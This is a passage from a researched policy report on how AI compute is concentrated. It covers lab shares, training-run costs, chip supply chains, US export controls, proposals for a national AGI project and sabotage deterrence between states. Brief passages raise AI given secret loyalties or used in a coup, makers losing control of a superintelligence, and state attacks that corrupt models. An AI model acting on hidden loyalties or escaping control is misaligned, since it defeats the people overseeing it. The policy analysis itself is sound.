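The last row compares chips in use with chips sold, some of which had not yet been installed, so it understates the labs' share. The first row overstates it because, if installation took two quarters, Google and Meta also had fewer chips running than Epoch's middle estimates assume. Using the low end of Epoch's range for both companies cuts the five labs' total to about 5.6 million chips, or 47 per cent of 12 million. Either way, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and the largest of them used between a tenth and a seventh.

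Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. To calculate it, square each competitor's share and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 1, and five equal rivals score 0.2. Among the five labs, the index is

0.28² + 0.26² + 0.19² + 0.16² + 0.10² ≈ 0.22,

which is what four or five equal rivals would score. Errors in the estimates make little difference. With DeepMind at the top of its interval and OpenAI at the bottom, the index is still only 0.25, the score of four equal rivals. It was also about 0.22 at the end of 2024, so the five labs' combined compute quadrupled in a year without becoming more unequal. Over the same year the likely leader changed from DeepMind to OpenAI, although the intervals overlap too much to be sure of the order at either date.

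An index for these five labs alone leaves out all other users. When their shares are measured against all 16 million running chips, the five contribute only 0.03, and the index for all users cannot be much higher unless some of the others are very large. Google owns a quarter of the world total and the other four hyperscalers own 46 per cent, so the index for owners is at least 0.115, however those four divide their part. On these numbers, a handful of companies own most of the chips, but no lab can use far more compute than the other labs.

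The compute outside the five labs is in use. Some of it ranks posts and advertisements, some belongs to smaller developers of language models, and some runs open-weight models for anyone who wants them. Work on images, video, biology and robotics also uses some. Both a challenger and the leading labs could in principle outbid these users.

### From 20 per cent to 80

The leading labs have been gaining on everyone else. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 the five together grew about 4.2-fold, while the world's stock of chips roughly tripled. Epoch's projection concerns only OpenAI and Anthropic, which probably had 15 to 20 per cent of running compute at the end of 2025. Suppose that they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is then

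20% × (4/3)^t.

It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 per cent within five. If the five labs' combined share grew at that pace from 38 per cent, it would reach 100 per cent of the world's chips in a little over three years.

Epoch AI calls this projection a naive illustration, and it is sensitive to small changes. Epoch's main estimate is that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025. Its alternative method, based on cloud spending, gives a larger fleet for 2024 and growth of only about 3.2-fold in 2025, barely more than the world's. At that rate, a 20 per cent share would take about a decade to double. Anthropic's growth is stronger evidence for the projection. Its compute rose almost sixfold in 2025, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e. That deal moved compute from one frontier lab to another, but the ownership of the chips did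 not change.

Several things could slow the two labs well before they reach 80 per cent. They would first have to take chips from other users, many of whom hold long-term contracts, and competition for capacity had already raised the price of a GPU-hour by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. OpenAI's own plans also imply slower growth. It expects to have at least roughly 10 gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 by the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

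The labs face a harder limit once there is little existing compute left to take over, because they can then grow no faster than manufacturers make chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To keep quadrupling compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even after allowing for better chips. In 2026 that spending was already approaching a trillion dollars a year, nearly 1 per cent of world output, and using up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Three more doublings would bring it to about eight trillion dollars a year, which Epoch thinks could happen only if AI itself made the economy grow dramatically faster.

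Neither lab had reached that limit by the autumn of 2026. Epoch's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending was still tripling each year. Even if the two labs used 80 per cent of the world's compute, they would rent most of it unless they started buying chips on a large scale, as Anthropic planned to do in 2026.

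## What it costs to train a frontier model

Estimates of what it costs to train an AI model vary widely because they count different things. Some cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Others include the earlier experiments, the researchers' pay or the data centre. The cost of the final run is the easiest to estimate from outside.

### The price of one run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a short formula:

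cost = FLOP / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that they reach in practice. It is below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP on chips rated at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. This is the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 and of the H800, a version made for China with slower connections between chips. At 30 per cent utilisation, each chip does about 1.07 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes 468 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $0.94 billion. With 100,000 chips, it would take about six and a half months.

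If utilisation falls to 15 per cent, the developer needs every chip for twice as long and the bill doubles to $1.87 billion. At 35 per cent it is $0.80 billion. Denain and Wu consider anything from 15 to 35 per cent plausible for the main phase of training, in which the model learns from existing text and examples. They assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Most of the work in that phase is inference, which uses chips less fully. If half of the 5 × 10^26 operations went to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, the run would again cost $1.87 billion, even with the other half at 30 per cent.

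The hourly price matters just as much. Denain and Wu allow for $1.50 to $3, so the example would cost between $0.70 billion and $1.40 billion. The rise of about 30 per cent in rental prices in early 2026 would by itself have added $280 million. Training with 8-bit numbers lowers the cost by about a third under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed. For closed models, outsiders also have to guess the number of operations.

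### What training costs an owner

Rental prices are a poor guide to the costs of companies that own their chips or have private deals for them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, worked out the cost to an owner instead. The owner still has the chips when training ends, but they are worth less, mainly because better ones have come onto the market. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value a year, in line with the rate at which new chips improve, and charged each run for the value lost while it lasted:

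cost ≈ V × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

V is the starting value of one chip plus its share of the servers and network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the annual rate of loss at the start, but the loss over a full year is 28 per cent because the value shrinks. If V is $30,000, a chip-hour costs about $1.10, and the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $520 million before electricity. Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, where costs based on rental prices were about twice as high on average.

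The estimates cover 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The cost of a final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the most expensive at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The trend line explains a little over half of the variation in cost between models. Growth was closer to threefold a year without the models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost is harder to estimate because Google did not sell them at the time.

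Buying the hardware to train a frontier model costs far more than using it for one training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the cost of the run. A developer that cannot rent or share hardware has to pay the full purchase price.

For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments and staff pay. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of it, research staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. The staff figures are rough because they are based on the number of contributors listed in each paper, typical industry salaries and share packages, and a guess that most contributors spent about a fifth of their time on the model. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because its paper lists 941 contributors.

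### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4 and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the cost would reach about $0.6 billion by then if it grew 2.0-fold a year and $2.3 billion if it grew 2.9-fold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that a developer would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year.

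OpenAI's spending doesn't support the earlier date. Denain and Wu estimate that the company spent a total of about $500 million on compute in 2024 for the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5, so none of those runs can have cost $1 billion. On the 2.4-fold trend, the most expensive model would have cost about $215 million in February 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out, or perhaps $430 million at rental prices. OpenAI's total is compatible with one run of that size and several smaller ones.

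Developers have not published the cost of their flagship models of 2025 and 2026, so estimates for those years can only be checked indirectly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and puts growth in the compute used for the largest runs at 4.6-fold a year. If that growth continued, the largest run reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP around the spring of 2026. Such a run would be the same size as the worked example, and so would have cost just under a billion dollars on rented hardware, or roughly half that on hardware the developer owned.

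OpenAI's budget is another rough check on the forecast. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, and a tenth of the research money goes to final training runs, as in 2024, OpenAI will spend $2.5 billion on the final runs of all its models. That is enough for at least one billion-dollar run. The forecast therefore looks about right, although both checks apply ratios from earlier years to a year for which nobody outside the labs has the figures.

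### How small a part the final run is

Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with all spending on research compute at OpenAI and two smaller developers from China, MiniMax and Z.ai. They had earlier estimated OpenAI's figures, and the Chinese companies disclosed theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu used the formula to estimate the cost of each model's final run, and matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later.

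| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

All three companies spent most of the money on things other than final training runs, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. The exact percentages are less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's research figure covers the computing services it bought but not the hardware it owned, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3 per cent. Final runs also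 keep chips busier than experiments do, so they account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent.

These shares are much lower than Cottier and colleagues had assumed. They took the total compute for developing a model to be 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, whereas OpenAI's 2024 spending implies a factor of ten. The figures differ partly because Cottier and colleagues tried to count only the compute for one model, while OpenAI's $5 billion also paid for research that led to no released model. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for that research too, so the larger factor is the better guide to its budget.

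A developer some way behind the leader may be able to skip part of this exploration by learning from the leader's work. MiniMax's high share would fit that explanation, but Z.ai's share would not. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to show whether the explanation is right.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost for an AI model is the $5.576 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave in its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3. The figure became famous a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many people took the $5.576 million as the cost of catching up with American labs that were spending billions.

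DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time and priced them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went to the main phase of training, and the rest went to teaching the model to handle longer texts and to final adjustments.

The formula gives a similar answer. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. At six operations per weight in use for each piece, that makes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same chip speed, utilisation and price as in the worked example, the run would cost $6.2 million, so DeepSeek's figure is believable for the computation it describes. V3 was a small run by frontier standards, and the worked example is about 150 times as large.

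DeepSeek says in its report that the $5.6 million figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. If V3's final run made up between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of the research compute behind the model, as final runs did at the other three companies, that compute cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. The figure also excludes salaries, the further training that turned V3 into R1, and the purchase of the 2,048 chips that V3 trained on. At $30,000 each, including servers and network, the chips would have cost about $60 million.

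V3 was still inexpensive to train. The fair comparison for its $5.6 million is the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on its final runs in 2024, about 90 times as much. Comparing it with OpenAI's entire $5 billion in research spending makes the gap look ten times larger.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's. The company spent $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch's *The finances of AI*. Its share-sale documents show $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The documents also show $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone, a rate at which Anthropic would spend its 2023 total in four days.

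These sums pay for serving customers as well as for research, so they are not the cost of making models. Some of the latest rise reflects higher prices. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that about half of the third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. Compute took 58 per cent of revenue that quarter, up from 48 per cent the quarter before. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff, about a sixth of what it spent on compute. For the four models Cottier and colleagues studied, staff cost at least 45 per cent as much as the hardware, but those figures cover development only.

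Owning the data centres costs even more. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. It would support about 900,000 H100e if its ratio of power to chips matched that of OpenAI's fleet. Those chips could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks, but the data centre would cost about forty times as much as the run.

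The up-front cost per gigawatt depends on whether you count only the power that reaches the servers or the power for the whole facility. Epoch AI has also estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, because cooling and other overheads take part of the supply. The annual cost depends even more on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI puts it at about $8.5 billion, including the up-front spending spread over the life of the site. That rises to $13 billion if the servers and network wear out or become obsolete in three years, and falls to $7 billion if they last seven, so an owner that must replace its chips every three years to keep up pays nearly twice as much a year.

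### Who can pay

Many large companies and governments could pay a billion dollars for one final training run, but far fewer could also fund the research that makes such a run worth doing. If OpenAI spends half of its 2026 compute budget on research, its research compute alone will cost $25 billion that year.

Even the hyperscalers, which have the largest incomes, are reaching the limit of what those incomes can cover. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that point, they have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

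OpenAI and Anthropic rely on investors and increasingly on customers. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, report that OpenAI's revenue rose from $13 billion a year to over $40 billion in the twelve months to August 2026. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter but still made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That is more than the roughly $141 billion it had raised in its history, as Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but only about a sixth of the $895 billion it has committed to spend. Most of the rest has to come from customers or lenders.

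Suppliers have taken on some of the risk. Dina describes a new company, funded by three banks and the investment firm Blackstone, that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic and had also put $8 billion into it through convertible loans by 2025. It may invest up to $5 billion more, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A lab can therefore spend far more than it earns, as long as suppliers and lenders believe in its future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic as a test case and concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier compute.

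Developers with less revenue have a weaker case to make to lenders. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. MiniMax's entire research compute budget of $141 million would not have paid for one training run of 10^26 FLOP at the prices in the worked example.

Training a frontier model may soon cost more than even the current leaders can pay. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that the hardware for the largest training run would cost about $200 billion by 2030 if past growth continued. The cost would be $30 billion in its low scenario, where AI progress disappoints and investment levels off, and about $1 trillion for one cluster in its high scenario, where investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

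### How many have passed 10^25 and 10^26

Regulators use the size of the training run to pick out the most capable models. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models that may pose "systemic risks". Under the worked example's assumptions, a run of that size costs about $19 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $190 million. DeepSeek-V3's training run was smaller than either. Over a year, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent enough on final training runs to pay for about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total across all its models.

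In early 2025, Epoch AI could identify only one model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one, and more than 200 by 2030. These figures cover only notable models, meaning those that set records, attract many citations or matter historically, and Epoch counts a model and its later variants as one.

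There are fewer developers than models, because one lab may train several such models. The number of developers is hard to establish, since the makers of closed models seldom disclose their training compute. In early 2025, xAI was the only developer on record above 10^26 FLOP. By the end of that year, all five leading labs had the hardware for such a run, and even the smallest fleet, SpaceXAI's, could have completed one in about a week. But a lab with enough chips may not have used them on one model, so a count of five for 10^26 FLOP is plausible but unconfirmed. The count is probably higher for 10^25 FLOP, because companies as small as MiniMax can afford a run of that size.

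A fixed threshold also stops marking the frontier as the largest training runs grow. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year after Grok 3, 10^26 FLOP will be only about a twentieth of the largest run's compute by the start of 2027. Epoch's report also counts the notable models each year that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The historical median is three. The number has grown by about 11 per cent a year, and extending that weak trend gives about seven models for 2026, from at most seven developers.

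## Who can withhold computing power and who can pool it

A developer that can afford a frontier model still needs somebody to sell or rent it the chips. The chips' owners can refuse, and so can the few companies that make the chips, their memory, or the machines used to manufacture them. Governments can forbid sales, and they could also pool many owners' chips in a single project.

### Why owners can refuse

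Whoever physically holds a chip controls its network connection and power supply, and so decides who can run programs on it. Sastry and colleagues call this excludability. Hackers sometimes break in, but the owner can expel them after noticing. Published ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Trained models fall in between, because a company can keep the weights secret, but anyone who steals or downloads them can copy them for almost nothing.

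Large collections of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is about as much as 20,000 American homes. An owner might still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and an outsider who finds the building can't tell which models run in it.

Future chips could make it possible to withhold computing power more precisely. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting how many other chips each chip can connect to, so that buyers could not combine them into a large cluster. They also discuss requiring several parties to agree before a training run can go ahead. Some of the ideas in the paper still need basic research, and its nineteen authors disagree about which would be desirable.

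### From lithography machines to power stations

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor could not appear quickly. Factories can make some advanced chips with older machines, but less efficiently.

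TSMC of Taiwan dominates the next step, making chips that other companies have designed. It had a record 72.5 per cent of this market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover all chips, including cheap ones, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips of 2020 at about 90 per cent and Samsung's at 10 per cent.

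AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked close to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Only three companies supply it in quantity. Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50 per cent, down from 58 a quarter earlier, and the American company Micron 18. Samsung may have taken the lead in the third quarter. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on export statistics, of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Buyers can therefore use one supplier's offer to bargain with another, although the two South Korean firms receive more than four-fifths of the revenue.

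Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip that includes the H100, at over 90 per cent among chip designers. That figure dates from the early 2020s and leaves out chips such as Google's TPUs. TPUs made up nearly 4 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, so Nvidia's share of all AI compute was at most about 80 per cent. A developer that Nvidia turned away could go to Google, Amazon or AMD, but TSMC makes their main AI chips as well as Nvidia's.

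The finished chips go into data centres, and the five American hyperscalers own most of the world's stock. No single firm controls the electricity, although GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*).

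Firms earlier in the chain can't switch off chips that a developer already has, but they can stop it from getting more. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so a developer that lost access to new chips at the start of the year would have had about a third of its former share by the end. ASML and TSMC have little commercial reason to cut a developer off, because they don't develop frontier models and they earn more when more customers compete for their products. Several of the companies that rent out chips may have more reason to, because they develop frontier models themselves.

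### Renting from competitors

Anthropic rents almost all of the chips it uses, mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its October 2026 prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, describes these arrangements. Between May and October 2026 it also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029.

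All four of these suppliers also develop AI. Anthropic warns that its three main suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could use what they learn about its business to compete with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic and buy access to its models, so a supplier that cut Anthropic off would lose rent, reduce the value of its investment and perhaps lose a product it uses. SpaceX rented out the whole of Colossus 1 to a competitor, even though its own AI lab had the smallest fleet of the leading five.

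Anthropic's contracts last from one to twenty years, so the more likely danger is that it cannot get additional chips in a shortage. It has some protection because it spent years building software that divides its work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which lets it move between suppliers. A small developer that rents from one cloud company has no such protection, and American law would rarely help it, because companies are generally free to choose their customers.

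Anthropic has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for $125.2 billion over five years. The programme should give Anthropic more control over its hardware, but the company will still depend partly on its competitors. Forlini lists Google, with $20 billion, and Amazon, with $15 billion, among Anthropic's largest sources of potential infrastructure financing, behind Broadcom's $42 billion.

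Renting computing power has allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to compete with Google, so concentrated ownership has not kept newcomers out of frontier AI so far. The owners had good reasons to rent to them, but those reasons would weaken if an owner came to believe its own lab could gain far more from the chips than any customer would pay.

### American controls on sales to China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia stayed within the limits by selling the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. A year later the government restricted the H800 too, so Nvidia designed the H20, which does arithmetic much more slowly but has plenty of memory.

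American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued a rule capping chip sales to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. In April it had also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but in August it agreed to let them resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which matches the H100's speed and has more memory, if the American government received 25 per cent. Meanwhile, the Chinese government discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

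In November 2026, the United States still banned shipments of its most advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. They rented some from Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that uses data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending Nvidia chips to China illegally. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

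On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule aimed at this kind of renting. ABC News reports that foreign data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify who uses their chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) places the restricted data centres in those countries, but ABC's account better fits the rule's stated aim of keeping companies based there from training advanced models on American chips. The rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence.

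The export controls have probably left Chinese developers with much less compute than they would otherwise have. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI chips, including smuggled ones. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. China's own factories have not made up the difference, partly because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. SMIC therefore makes its best chips on older equipment.

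Critics argue that the controls push China to build a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers. Evertiq reports that SMIC's revenue grew by 20 per cent in one quarter of 2026, faster than TSMC's or Samsung's. This is weak evidence for the critics' argument, because SMIC makes many kinds of chips and Beijing has subsidised chipmaking through a national fund since 2014. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 is better evidence, as it suggests that the government will accept less compute now to give domestic chipmakers more customers.

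Export controls seem to have affected China's models less than its supply of chips. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, after nearly three years of controls. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Controls also take time to work, since developers can keep using chips they bought or smuggled in earlier.

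### A single national project

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that Washington would seriously consider such a programme around 2026 or 2027. Supporters often cite security first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and treats this as a reason for the government to help protect the labs' research.

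Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed that it would cost as much, as a share of the economy, as the Apollo programme did at its peak, or about $244 billion a year for three years. With 80 per cent of that spent on chips that improve by 30 per cent a year, a run of 100 days would reach

$244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 0.8 × (2.2 × 10^10) × 2 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

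Here 2.2 × 10^10 is the number of 16-bit operations per second that a dollar of H100 buys. The 2 accounts for the switch to faster 8-bit numbers, 0.4 is utilisation, and the last factor is the number of seconds in 100 days. Berg and Ho also projected that if chip sales followed their trend, the United States would have 27 million H100e, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their overall estimate was 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's run.

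The chips have arrived sooner than they expected. If the world had about 44 million H100e in July 2026 and 72 per cent of them were in the United States, the country already had about 32 million. Running together at 40 per cent of their 8-bit speed, they could complete 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. But the government would have to take them from every other user, including the businesses that pay for them.

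Power would be a greater problem than Berg and Ho suggest. They calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, which new gas plants could supply. They thought the government could speed up construction with the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. But OpenAI's data centres have a little over a kilowatt of power for each H100e, and at that rate the project would need about 29 gigawatts. Berg and Ho's lower figure relies on more efficient chips. They also seem to assume that a chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed draws only 40 per cent of its rated power, when in practice it draws a good deal more. Supplying about 29 gigawatts to one site would be very difficult, so a run of this size would probably need many sites.

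A smaller project that combined existing fleets would need no new power plants. Berg and Ho estimate that it would have four to five times the compute of the largest single project, and that larger models would arrive about a year sooner. The ratio was similar at the end of 2025, when the five leading labs together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. The project would still need time for the smaller experiments that precede a very large run. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for starting the project, could cut off its supply of new chips.

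### The case against centralising

Davidson and Hadshar, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, compare one Western AGI project with several. A single project would stop Western companies from racing each other and perhaps neglecting safety. But competition gives them reasons to examine each other's systems and make safer products, and regulation could limit the worst of the racing. A larger American lead over China might give the United States time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan.

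Their main worry is about power inside the country that runs the project. Competing labs have experts who can spot misconduct at other labs, and they have to sell access to their best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its best systems for itself and would probably work very closely with the government. That would make it easier for a few people to give the AI secret loyalties or use it in a coup. The project's founders could require it to sell access and submit to outside checks, but the project might ignore those rules once it had enough power.

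Davidson and Hadshar see security arguments for and against centralising. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but its models would be a more valuable target. They conclude that centralising is probably harmful overall, though they are very unsure and would reconsider if it turned out that only a single project could keep its models safe from theft. If *America's Superintelligence Project* is right about Chinese penetration of the labs, current security is poor, but the government could demand or provide better security at several separate companies.

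*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a national race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, defeats its own purpose. The case for racing assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. A system that powerful could also cause a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overpower American democracy.

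Katzke and Futerman therefore compare the situation to a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other is holding back too. This makes inspection very valuable, and large computing sites are among the easier things to inspect. The argument works only against people who expect a national project to bring a decisive advantage. Someone who wants the project for better security or ordinary economic gains can accept the whole argument and still favour the project.

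### Sabotage by rival states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage such a project before it was complete. They think the threat of sabotage discourages states from trying, and they call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They therefore reject a national race for a monopoly on superintelligence, which they think would provoke the sabotage that defeats it.

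Because compute is concentrated, a state can plausibly threaten to disrupt a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that their supply chains are fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks ranging from hacking and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories. It also says that this kind of deterrence is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects.

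Wildeford and Delaney doubt that these conditions hold. AI improves gradually, so no single step calls for a response as clearly as a nuclear attack would. A state might not know how capable its rival's systems were, and an attack on them might fail or do only temporary damage. Attacking is also dangerous, since American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

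Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by disrupting the dangerous project itself, while nuclear deterrence works through retaliation. A state therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike or prove who attacked it. They also propose a clear limit, the point at which a large fleet of AI systems takes over AI research without people. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that such systems could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, it would take months or years.

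Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, object that a country that gives up its AI project for fear of sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja have a weaker answer to this objection. They say the threat would still force the country to spend heavily on protection and would slow it down. That is probably true, but slowing a rival achieves much less than deterring it.

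Sabotage also becomes less effective as chips spread. An attacker that disabled all the very large AI data centres in Epoch's July 2026 count would leave nearly three-quarters of the world's compute untouched. The attack would interrupt the largest training runs, but many of the remaining fleets could still train a strong model. Attacks on TSMC or ASML would limit everyone's future supply of chips, including the attacker's if it relied on their products.

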